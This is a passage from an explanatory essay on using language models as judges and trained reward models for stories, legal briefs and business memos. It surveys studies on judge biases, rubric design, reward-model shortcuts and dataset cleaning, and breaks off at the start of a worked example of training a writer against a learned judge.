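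Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, found independent evidence of a similar weakness. They paid 26 trained writers to go through passages and mark which phrases were new, which made sense on their own and which fitted the context. In one passage, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that was new but didn't fit. Leading models did much better than chance at finding the phrases that the writers considered creative, but had more trouble finding the ones that didn't fit. A model like this, used as a judge, will tend to credit a strange image for its novelty and miss that it makes no sense in context.

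In the same study, however, the best model's novelty scores predicted which passages expert writers preferred in separate data. Organisers may therefore be able to control a judge's preference for ornament by asking about fit as a separate question and checking the answers against experts' judgments. They can also test for this preference by adding a simile to every second sentence of stories that experts liked and seeing whether the judge's scores go up.

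### Do judges prefer stories by machines?

The three language models in Ismayilzada and colleagues' experiment rated machine-written stories far above people's, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models writing the stories. They collected 100 stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models write 20 stories each. People and one open-source model then rated all 200 stories for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. The table gives four of the eleven average ratings, apparently out of five.

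| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two sets of stories, except that they found the AI stories more elaborate and authentic. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased towards machine writing. The novelty scores support this conclusion, since the judge's differed by 0.70 points between the two sets and people's differed by 0.15.

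The creativity row supports them less well. The judge's gap of 0.10 is about the same as the people's 0.11, and it is significant only because the judge's ratings hardly varied. The judge gave every AI story five out of five for creativity. Identical scores are useless for ranking, whichever side the judge favours, and pairwise comparisons would have forced it to choose.

The judge also did badly when it rated only the human stories, so a bias towards machine writing can't be the reason. Its rankings were almost unrelated to people's for surprise (a rank correlation of 0.01) and only weakly related for creativity (0.23). It did best on elaboration (0.31), the easiest of these qualities to see on the surface of a text.

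The experiment used a single judge, the two sets of stories were written for different prompts, and the human writers were Reddit users rather than professionals. The experiment is good evidence against using this kind of judge to decide whether people or machines write better stories, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in the best current models.

### Does training spread a taste for the predictable?

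A worse possibility is that training gives a model the same habits as a writer and as a judge. Developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on example answers and then on pairs of answers that people have ranked. This makes its writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing when judging, the judge would not score a model higher for learning to write more originally.

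Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. The models from every stage wrote very short stories on ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To measure how predictable a story was, the researchers recorded the probability another model assigned to each word or part of a word based on the text before it.

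Training made the stories more predictable, as the researchers had feared. As measured by an outside model, stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising than those from before training, and stories from the trained Zephyr models were 24 to 25 per cent less surprising. But when the trained models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one had grown by less than one percentage point in every case.

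With only ten prompts, the experiment could have missed a small shift. The researchers calculate that the preference could have grown by up to about 5 points for pairs that differed most in predictability, and 2.7 points for an average pair. The judge from one model family also slightly preferred predictable stories before any chatbot training. So this result is compatible with Tutone and colleagues', because a judge can prefer machine prose without having acquired that preference at this stage of training.

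The judges had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models that grade public leaderboards. It is unclear whether the result holds for those larger models. For now, concerns about length and order have stronger evidence behind them.

### Memos, spreadsheets and slides

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses model judges for two tests of professional work. The first, GDPval-AA, gives each model GDPval's 220 public tasks and a computer and web browser to complete them. A panel of judge models then chooses between unlabelled deliverables, a job that professionals did in GDPval. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either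 way, so the ratings don't show which of the three is best. They also don't show whether a professional would have done better, because the scale is anchored to another AI model.

The second test, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. Each project has a large collection of emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. Judges mark each deliverable against yes-or-no criteria. They also compare deliverables in pairs and decide separately which is, in Artificial Analysis's words, "more thorough, analytically rigorous, and well-supported" and which is "more professionally presented".

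In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash make the comparisons, and three slightly older models from the same developers apply the criteria. Each verdict comes from one judge drawn from the panel, not from a vote of all three, so it is no more reliable than a single judge. Dividing the verdicts among three judges does reduce the effect of favouritism. If each judge gave its own family a nine-point advantage, a Claude model would gain three points overall. Models from developers without a judge on the panel, such as Meta, would gain nothing.

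When applying the criteria, the judge sees the deliverable but not the source files. It is told to check that a citation is present and specific, and not to fail a memo because it can't look the source up. A memo could therefore cite page 14 of a customer survey for a figure that isn't there and still pass, unless another criterion gives the right figure. Artificial Analysis handles this better in its version of Harvey's legal test, where the graders check each deliverable against the source documents and a serious fabrication reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

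Asking separate questions about analysis and presentation is useful because a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, the model scored about 90 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra met more of the criteria and won more comparisons on analysis, but its presentation was worse than that of Sol, which remained the best of all models on presentation. On GDPval-AA, Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol, which corresponds to winning 44 per cent of comparisons between the two.

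The split shows that the judges' two scores didn't just reflect one general impression. It also suggests a reason for the fall on GDPval-AA, where judges give a single overall verdict and a plain-looking document may lose to a better-looking one. That is a guess, and Artificial Analysis offers a different explanation, which is that Astra may have done less work, since it took 24 steps per task, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. The presentation result is also harder to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol is on the panel. If it was already a judge in September, part of its lead could come from scoring its own layouts too highly.

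Based on these results, a consultancy whose designers reformat every memo would choose Astra, but one that sends the model's slides straight to the client might not. If the results had been combined into a single score, neither firm would have seen that there was a choice to make.

### Splitting up the rubric or splitting up the answer

Anyone who uses a rubric with a model judge has to decide whether to give the model the whole rubric at once or break the marking into smaller questions. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods on work that experts had already marked. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's marks and the experts', as a percentage of the marking scale, for three of the report's four collections of work.

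| Method | School essays | Biology answers | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 13.1 | 12.9 | 43.6 |
| One listed item at a time | – | 14.4 | – |
| A model splits criteria into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | – | 23.5 |
| Software searches for the best prompt | 20.2 | 12.2 | 46.9 |

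The simplest method was best or nearly best in every case. On the essays, which are closest to a brief or a memo, three of the four methods performed about equally with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and only the prompt search was clearly worse. With GPT-4o as the judge, splitting the criteria raised the error from 11.9 to 15.5 per cent. The complicated methods may have failed because the researchers tuned two of them, the weights for the sub-criteria and the prompt search, on answers a model had generated. Those answers may not have resembled the real ones.

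Breaking up the work did help weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent when it considered one item at a time, presumably because it had been losing track of items in a long list. All five judges are now old models, and current ones probably need this help even less.

On the essays, GPT-4.1's judgments were slightly closer to the experts' than those of three administrative assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The assistants had no special training in writing, so this result supports replacing untrained raters with a model but doesn't show that a model could replace editors.

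One method for evaluating legal answers divides the answer, rather than the rubric, into parts. Researchers at the legal technology company Robin AI and at Amazon asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*). The lawyers said they mentally separate it into individual assertions, check whether each is true and relevant, and then look for what is missing. The researchers had a model do the same.

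In one example, the question is what a contract's payment terms are. The judge finds two correct and relevant assertions in the answer and one that is true but irrelevant, and it lists one important point that the answer left out. Correctness is the number of correct assertions divided by correct plus incorrect ones, or 2/2 here. Precision divides the correct ones by correct plus irrelevant, and recall divides them by correct plus missing. Both are 2/3, so the overall relevance score, which combines them, is also 2/3.

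These relevance scores correlated with lawyers' marks at 0.37 on the company's own contracts and 0.35 on a public collection. That is clearly better than word-overlap measures such as ROUGE, which reached no more than 0.25, and two ready-made model judges, which were close to zero. But a correlation of 0.37 still leaves most of the variation in the lawyers' marks unexplained. The researchers used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers and another to judge them, but using two versions of the same model is a poor safeguard against a judge favouring familiar writing.

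RAND's result and the legal one can be reconciled. Checking assertions one by one loses little when the question is whether a contract says that invoices are due in 45 days. But an essay's persuasiveness depends on how its parts work together, which such checks can miss. In the bakery case, counting correct assertions would not have shown why the property lawyer preferred memo A, which was that it gave the answer in its first sentence.

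### Ranking business plans

Strategy is the hardest of the three kinds of work to judge because even experts often can't say which plan will succeed. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts rank business models, meaning descriptions of how a company would make money. One study used 60 AI-written business models, and another used 60 competition entries. The researchers varied the language model, the role it was told to play and the wording of the request.

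Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the resulting rankings tended to resemble the experts'. A single chatbot answer about which of two strategies is better is therefore unreliable, and an easy improvement is to ask different models in different ways. But as with a panel of strategists, combining answers doesn't remove an error that all the models share, such as a bias toward confident prose.

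Other experiments had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), models' evaluations of business plans correlated positively with those of experienced investors. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how three model judges and people ranked marketing ideas, and the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.60 depending on the judge and the kind of request. One of its judging prompts rewarded a single clear idea in a confident tone, without hedging. That may suit an advertising slogan, but the hedges are often the most valuable part of a market-entry memo. *Creativity Benchmark* concluded that model judges are at most a coarse filter.

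Agreement with experts is also a doubtful target here. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared rankings of new ventures with how the ventures later turned out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated with the outcomes at 0.74, while the rankings of three investors with MBAs correlated at between 0.04 and 0.45. A correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck. The gap between Gemini and the best investor wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Still, a model judge that perfectly matched the weakest investor's ranking would have done about as well as chance.

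### Decisions a model judge can support

A model judge is good enough when differences in quality are large or a mistake would do little harm. It can discard the worst five of eight drafts before an editor reads the rest, or show a developer that last night's version of a model has started writing nonsense. It can also check a brief's individual claims against the record, if it has the record.

A language model judge shouldn't decide close contests. Suppose a check against expert judgments shows that the judge may favour one system's style by up to five points. If that system then wins 53 per cent of 10,000 comparisons, the bias could explain its entire lead, even though the margin of error from chance is only one point.

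A language model judge cannot do much to reduce the number of expert verdicts needed for an accurate win rate. Suppose a judge gives system B a win rate of 60 per cent over thousands of pairs. Experts read 300 of those pairs and give B 54 per cent, while the judge gave it 61 per cent on the same 300. The natural correction is to subtract the seven-point difference from the judge's overall figure, which leaves 53 per cent. If the judge and experts agree on 90 per cent of pairs, this estimate is as precise as having experts read about 780 pairs. At 70 per cent agreement, it is slightly less precise than using the 300 expert verdicts alone. A more careful formula gives the judge's verdicts less weight, but at GDPval's 66 per cent agreement between judge and experts, it would reduce the experts' reading by only about a tenth. A judge is unlikely to get near 90 per cent agreement on work where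 experts agree with one another 71 per cent of the time.

The judge can help more by selecting which pairs of texts the experts read. If its verdict changes when the two texts are swapped, or if judges from different developers disagree, the pair is probably close or unusual, and reading it is a better use of an expert's time than reading a pair in which one text is obviously better. The experts should also read some randomly chosen pairs, including ones on which all the judges agreed, because every judge may have preferred a story full of senseless metaphors.

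## Learning a judge from examples, and what examples leave out

A prompted judge scores a story by standards it already has, and the organisers can change those only by rewording the instructions. A reward model learns its standard from pairs of texts that people have compared. The quality of its scores depends on what the preferred texts had in common, which may include features those people never considered.

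### Fitting a reward model

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r, for the whole text. For each pair, the training procedure then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

Here the "better" text is the one people preferred. The sigmoid is the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. If the model scores the editors' favourite at 1.8 and the other story at 0.6, it gives their choice a probability of 77 per cent and the loss is 0.26. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 23 per cent and the loss rises to 1.46.

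A toy reward model with only two weights is enough to show an update. It scores a market-entry memo as

r = a × (number of pages) + b × (number of assumptions tested)

An expert prefers a three-page memo that tests two of its assumptions over a two-page memo that tests one. Both of the model's weights start at zero, so it scores both memos at 0 and gives the expert's choice a probability of 50 per cent. The loss is 0.69.

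The training procedure now multiplies the step size (say 0.4) by the amount by which the probability fell short of 1 (here 0.5) and by the difference between the memos on each feature (one page, and one assumption), then adds the result to that feature's weight. Both weights rise to 0.2. The preferred memo now scores 1.0 and the other 0.6. This gives the expert's choice a probability of 60 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.51. A second verdict of the same kind would add only 0.16 to each weight, because the shortfall is now 0.4.

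A real reward model has billions of weights, and none of them stands for "assumptions tested". But training updates them the same way. Each weight moves in whichever direction widens the gap, and moves further when the model was more wrong.

A model this large can memorise its training pairs, so developers measure its accuracy on pairs they kept out of training. This held-out accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the model scores the preferred text higher, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

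### Learning from Reddit's votes

Tens of thousands of expert comparisons would be expensive, so researchers often use judgements that people have already made for other reasons. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas, others write stories based on them, and readers upvote the stories they like. The collection has 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023 for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. Both stories in a pair respond to the same idea. For example, one idea called for a story of fifty words or fewer with a twist, and the winning story describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that the singer is in the shower.

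Raw vote counts are misleading because stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the later story had more votes. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with close vote counts. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65 per cent of the time, so they sorted the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

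To check whether the cleaning helped, the researchers trained a small model on less carefully filtered votes and tested it on the cleaned pairs. Without the rule about posting times, its accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. With that rule but no correction for length, it reached 70 per cent and strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs. The same model did better when trained on the cleaned set, although the other two sets were much larger (395,000 and 1.03 million pairs).

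| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained reward model, 8 billion parameters | 78% |
| Trained language model that replies only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Trained language model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, prompted | 58% |

Training made a small model better at this than the best prompted judge of early 2025, which was much larger. Current prompted models may do as well, but training a small model on examples is still a cheap way to get a judge that can evaluate thousands of drafts.

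The labels are votes from whoever was reading the forum, though *UniCreative* (2026) wrongly describes LitBench's pairs as "expert-annotated". Fein and colleagues read fifty pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. They also trained a simple model on 32 features that software extracted from the stories. In that model, the feature most strongly associated with winning was a detailed account of the protagonist's thoughts, and the feature most strongly associated with losing was sustained first-person narration. An editor may share the forum's liking for wit, but wouldn't turn down the library story because it is in the first person.

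### Does it help to reason first?

Generative reward models give their verdicts in words. Some reply only "A" or "B", while others write out their reasoning first. Reasoning first helps with mathematics, but on LitBench it unexpectedly lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Correctness*. They built WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs of texts by language models (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese). The texts range from poems and scripts to proposals and product manuals.

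The researchers wanted to test judgements of style and originality, so they first removed texts with serious errors in grammar or fact. Eleven trained evaluators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair went into the collection if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't too different. The researchers report that ordinary reward models averaged 52.7 per cent on these pairs and that generative ones that reason first achieved 81.8 per cent. The full results are less clear-cut:

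| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | no | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | no | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | no | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | no | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The 81.8 per cent is one model's result in one language. In English, the other two models that reason did no better than RM-Mistral, which doesn't reason. AceMath is a grader for mathematics, so its failure with poems isn't surprising. Its English scores are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. When Ying and colleagues prompted chatbots to judge the same pairs, the reasoning models had no advantage. OpenAI's o3 got 48.1 per cent in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro,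 which doesn't reason first, got 68.7.

The control for length didn't work well either. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians are closer (962 and 792), so much of the difference comes from some very long preferred texts. Still, a judge that always picked the longer text would probably beat chance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, repeats the claim that they are length-matched.

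The two experiments also compared different things. Fein and colleagues trained models on the same votes with and without reasoning. Ying and colleagues compared finished models that several teams had trained on different data, so reasoning is one of many possible causes of the differences among them.

How a model learns to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons. In LitBench, the model learned by copying explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70 per cent of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested several methods on LitBench's stories with a four-billion-parameter model. The model was right 60.0 per cent of the time before training and 64.7 per cent after learning to copy a larger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and training strengthened whatever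 led to the right verdict, raised accuracy to 83.2 per cent. At every size tested, models trained this way were more accurate than models that only gave an answer. However, the ranking often reversed when the researchers used these judges to train other models to write.

But "the right verdict" in this experiment came from another model, a 32-billion-parameter one that Raychev and colleagues had trained on the votes. It agreed with 79 per cent of held-out votes, and its verdicts served as the labels for the smaller judges. The 83.2 per cent therefore measures how well a small model imitates the larger one. The judges that only gave an answer also learned by a different method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. All three RM-R1 models learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, yet two did poorly on WritingPreferenceBench. A developer should try both kinds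 of judge on its own experts' comparisons before paying for the extra computation that reasoning requires.

### Many rules fit the same pairs

In the worked example, the expert may have preferred the three-page memo because it tested more assumptions. The update raised the weight on length by just as much, since the verdict gave no reason to favour one feature over the other. More verdicts don't help if the pairs are all alike:

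| Pair | Preferred memo | Other memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 pages, 2 assumptions tested | 2 pages, 1 tested |
| 2 | 5 pages, 3 tested | 4 pages, 2 tested |
| 3 | 4 pages, 4 tested | 3 pages, 3 tested |
| 4 | 2 pages, 1 tested | 1 page, none tested |

In every pair, the better memo is one page longer and tests one more assumption. The gap between the two scores is therefore always a + b, and the loss depends only on that sum. Any two weights that add up to 2 give each expert choice a probability of 88 per cent. The last column below shows the results for a new pair, a two-page memo that tests three assumptions and a three-page memo that tests two.

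| Rule | a (pages) | b (assumptions) | Probability of each choice in the set | Probability that the short, deep memo wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length counts | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Only depth counts | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Both count equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Length counts and depth hurts | 3 | −1 | 88% | 2% |

The four rules disagree about the new pair, but no number of pairs like the first four would distinguish between them. Held-out accuracy wouldn't either, because held-out pairs normally come from the same collection, so all four rules would score 100 per cent.

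Real collections are messier, but they have the same problem. For any rule that fits a finite set of choices, another rule fits equally well and disagrees about some text outside the set. Which one the model learns depends on its earlier training and on how easily it can detect each feature. A language model can easily detect length, while recognizing that a memo's writer has tested an assumption requires some understanding of the argument. The JudgmentBench comparisons would therefore have made poor training data, because the output meant to be better was nearly always longer.

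The usual remedy is to add matched pairs, which differ in the quality that should count but not in the one that shouldn't. Suppose the expert compares two three-page memos and prefers the one that tests an extra assumption. The length-only rule gives that choice a probability of 50 per cent and the depth-only rule gives it 88, so the choice is evidence for the depth-only rule. Balancing a whole collection by length, as Fein and colleagues did, has a similar effect, because length no longer predicts the winner. When they skipped this step, their small model preferred longer stories, which is good evidence that the step is needed.

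Balancing the lengths also meant deciding that length shouldn't count in itself, which the researchers couldn't determine from the votes. Some of the longer stories on Reddit probably won because they had room to develop a character, so the researchers gave up some votes that may have reflected real quality.

Matched pairs also cover only the differences someone has thought of. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *StoryAlign* when they trained a reward model to pick the best of four stories. They first used stories by people as the better examples and stories by models as the worse ones. The resulting reward model was right less than 30 per cent of the time on their test, where guessing gets 25 per cent. The researchers suspect that it had learned to spot superficial signs of human prose, which don't help it choose between two stories by models.

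They replaced those pairs with closer matches. In some pairs, a language model had rewritten a person's story to add a specific flaw, such as an ending that no longer followed from the plot. In others, models had written both stories, but only one of the models had been given a human author's continuation of the opening. Trained on about 100,000 pairs of these and other kinds, their better model reached 75.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.3 per cent for GPT-4o, the best existing judge they tested. Replacing the flawed rewrites with ordinary pairs of model-written stories lowered accuracy to 69.9 per cent.

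For about a third of the test's 1,133 items, four language models ranked the stories and English students then checked the order, so the test doesn't purely measure human taste. The trained model also seems to have found a new shortcut. Sentence length varied more in the stories it chose than in the ones the test counted as best. Such variation is typical of human writing, and the model may have learned to treat it as a sign of quality. A developer could test for this by splitting and joining sentences in a story without changing anything else, but would have to suspect the shortcut first.

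### Writing unlike any of the examples

Suppose someone writes the library story entirely as overdue notices, which grow stranger and sadder over forty years. An editor might love it. But in the reward model's training pairs, official language and lists appeared only in stories that lost, because the people who used them were mostly bad writers. The model will probably give the notices a low score, and the training pairs couldn't have corrected this because they contained no good examples of such a story.

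Every collection covers a limited range. LitBench's stories average about 550 words and come from amateurs on one forum. When Fein and colleagues tried their best reward model on five other collections, most of them with labels from experts and many with texts by language models, it did little better than chance:

| Collection | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 67% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 54% |
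| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 48% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47% |

In total, the model got 2,463 of 4,736 verdicts right, or 52 per cent, compared with 78 per cent on new stories from its own forum. Transfer can also fail in the other direction. WQRM, a reward model trained on professional writers' edits, scored 24.0 per cent on the *StoryAlign* test, about the same as guessing. These failures have at least two possible causes: the new texts were of a different kind, and the people judging them wanted different things. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore no evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

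A more direct test used new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Fein and colleagues had their reward model rank the stories written for each of 40 prompts, then showed people the top-ranked and bottom-ranked ones. The 46 participants chose the top-ranked story 56.4 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model works on new stories, and it did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was at chance according to the paper's 2025 version. But the best and worst stories in a large batch should be the easiest to tell apart. Part of the drop from 78 per cent occurs because one person's choice is harder to predict than the total of many votes. The rest suggests that the model can't distinguish well between stories that all come from chatbots.

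The remedy is to collect fresh labels on whatever the judge now has to score. The best evidence that this works comes from outside writing. In one of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues compared a reward model that received new comparisons throughout training with one that received them only at the start. The comparisons were based on the games' true scores rather than human judgments. When the reward model received only early comparisons, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The researchers attributed this to the early comparisons not covering what the program did later.

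For a company that uses a trained judge to evaluate market-entry memos, this means asking strategists to compare pairs of recent memos whenever the system that writes them changes. Two hundred comparisons are enough to notice that the judge's agreement with the strategists has fallen from 75 per cent to 60. They can't show whether the judge recognises a kind of excellence that the system has never produced, so it's worth commissioning a few brilliant, unconventional memos from people and adding those to the pairs.

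### One bit per verdict

A verdict on a pair has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. All the verdicts in LitBench's training set would fit into about 5.5 kilobytes, the size of roughly 900 words of plain text. A verdict carries less information when the judge can make mistakes. In JudgmentBench, individual lawyers favoured the output meant to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, which amounts to about 0.08 bits per comparison. A reward model can learn from so little only because it already encodes a great deal of information about language, and training on the verdicts selects which parts of that information it uses.

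A perfectly reliable answer can at best halve the number of possible standards. If all the remaining standards predict the same choice, as with the four pairs of memos, the answer rules out none of them. An expert's reason can rule out far more. If an expert prefers a memo because "it tests whether the largest rival would cut its prices," that rules out a standard that only counts pages. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) makes a related criticism of reward models such as LitBench's, which don't explain why one story is better than another.

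So far, adding written reasons to the training data has given mixed results. Explanations lowered accuracy in LitBench and raised it by less than five points in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues. In both cases a language model wrote the explanations without access to the readers' reasons for their votes, so they were plausible guesses. When Fein and colleagues analysed the explanations that prompted judges gave, they found that verdicts were more often right when the explanation discussed the plot, but that most features of an explanation had little relation to accuracy. Experts' own reasons should be more informative, provided the experts give the reasons that actually led to their verdicts.

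Even honest experts can't fully explain their judgments in words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much they can explain. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had voted on, published, accepted or given prizes to, in seven fields including law and fiction. For each task, they trained one model on the texts themselves and another on the texts' scores against written criteria. Software had generated these criteria by comparing successful and unsuccessful texts. If the criteria captured everything that influenced people's choices, the two models would predict those choices equally well.

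In law, journalism, mathematics and programming, the criteria accounted for at least 85 per cent of what the researchers could predict, compared with 61 to 85 per cent in creative writing, humour and peer review. Written reasons should therefore help more with a brief than with a short story. This is only a rough guide, because the legal tasks involved patents, answers on a legal forum and public comments on regulations rather than briefs. Some of the remainder may be patterns that people could describe but the software missed, although the researchers tried to estimate how much those would add.

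The researchers also found that the more weight a model gave to the written criteria, the more it lost the preferences that the criteria didn't capture. A developer who collects reasons should therefore keep the verdicts as well. If an editor's reasons all favour one story but the editor prefers the other, the verdict reflects something that the reasons left out.

### A taste that belongs to nobody

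Reddit readers usually vote on stories one at a time. Someone who upvotes one story in a LitBench pair may never have opened the other, so the pair can record a preference that no reader expressed. A reward model trained on these pairs learns the forum's average taste. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the collection reflects the consensus of those groups.

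Averaging readers' tastes can make a judge much less accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of a magazine's readers like endings that leave questions open, 40 per cent like everything resolved, and each reader follows that taste nine times out of ten. A single judge for all readers does best by always choosing the open ending, and is right 58 per cent of the time. Neither a larger model nor more anonymous pairs could improve on that. But three choices from one reader would show which kind of ending that reader likes about 97 per cent of the time, and a judge that used them would be right about 88 per cent of the time on that reader's later choices.

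Real tastes differ in many more ways than this, so learning one reader's taste takes far more than three choices. This is why *PEBS* combines each rater's record with the average. *The Reader is the Metric* fitted separate models to individual readers, but most of those readers had judged only one collection, so the models are only weak evidence that a personal judge would work on new kinds of story.

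Spangher and colleagues provide indirect evidence that pooling judgements changes what a model learns. Across their tasks, written criteria captured less of the predictable preference when more people had judged the work (the correlation between the number of judges and the size of this gap was 0.46). Community votes were the hardest to put into words, and selections by editors or prize juries were the easiest. The researchers suggest that large groups develop a shared sense of quality that nobody can fully state. Alternatively, a large vote may mix several tastes, which a single list of criteria describes badly.

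An organiser can avoid some of this by deciding, before collecting any labels, whose taste the judge should learn. A magazine that wants a judge with its own editors' taste should train it on their choices and record who made each one. The magazine can still pool the choices later, but it couldn't separate them by editor if they were anonymous.

### Facts that aren't on the page

Two lawyers compare the same two summary-judgment briefs. One brief leads with the argument that the plaintiff sued too late, and the other leads with the weakness of the plaintiff's evidence. The first lawyer will appear before a judge who has rejected the lateness argument twice this year, so she picks the brief about the evidence. The second lawyer has a different judge and picks the brief about lateness, and both lawyers may be right.

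A reward model given only the briefs receives the same pair twice with opposite labels, so its best prediction is a 50 per cent probability for each brief. A larger model would do no better, and labels from more lawyers would only show how common each kind of judge is. The same problem arises with a market-entry memo if one client already owns a warehouse in the country and another doesn't. It can also arise with fiction, since an editor may turn down an excellent library story because the magazine printed one last month.

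The 85 per cent that Spangher and colleagues report for law doesn't include this kind of knowledge, because it is a share of what a model can predict from the text. If a decision depended on the client or the court, their method counts that part as noise or personal preference.

Developers can remove the influence of context from the labels. Fein and colleagues did this with posting times, which affected the votes but had nothing to do with the stories, and Spangher and colleagues screened out similar signals, such as the time of day. This makes sense when the context is irrelevant to quality. But a court's past rulings are highly relevant to the quality of a brief, so in that case the developer should give the reward model the same information the lawyer had. If both briefs came with a paragraph on the judge's record, the model could learn that the better opening depends on the court.

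There is much less evidence for this remedy than for balancing lengths. LitBench, WritingPreferenceBench and *StoryAlign* give the judge a writing prompt and the texts, but no information about a client or an editor. The remedy also depends on experts knowing which facts influenced them. A litigator who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years may choose the right brief without remembering the two rulings that led her to prefer it. Asking "what would have to be different for you to choose the other one?" may reveal some of those facts. Because others will still be missing, a firm can have the lawyer on the case compare a few dozen pairs before it relies on the reward model's scores. With fifty pairs, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about 13 points either way, which is small enough to detect a reward model that misses something important about the case, but not one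 that is slightly inaccurate.

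## Training a writer against a learned judge

Once a reward model can score drafts in seconds, a developer can use it to train a second model, the writer. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several drafts for the same prompt.

### One step with four drafts

Suppose the writer produces four drafts about the lighthouse keeper's final shift, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.72. Each draft's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

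| Draft | Score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
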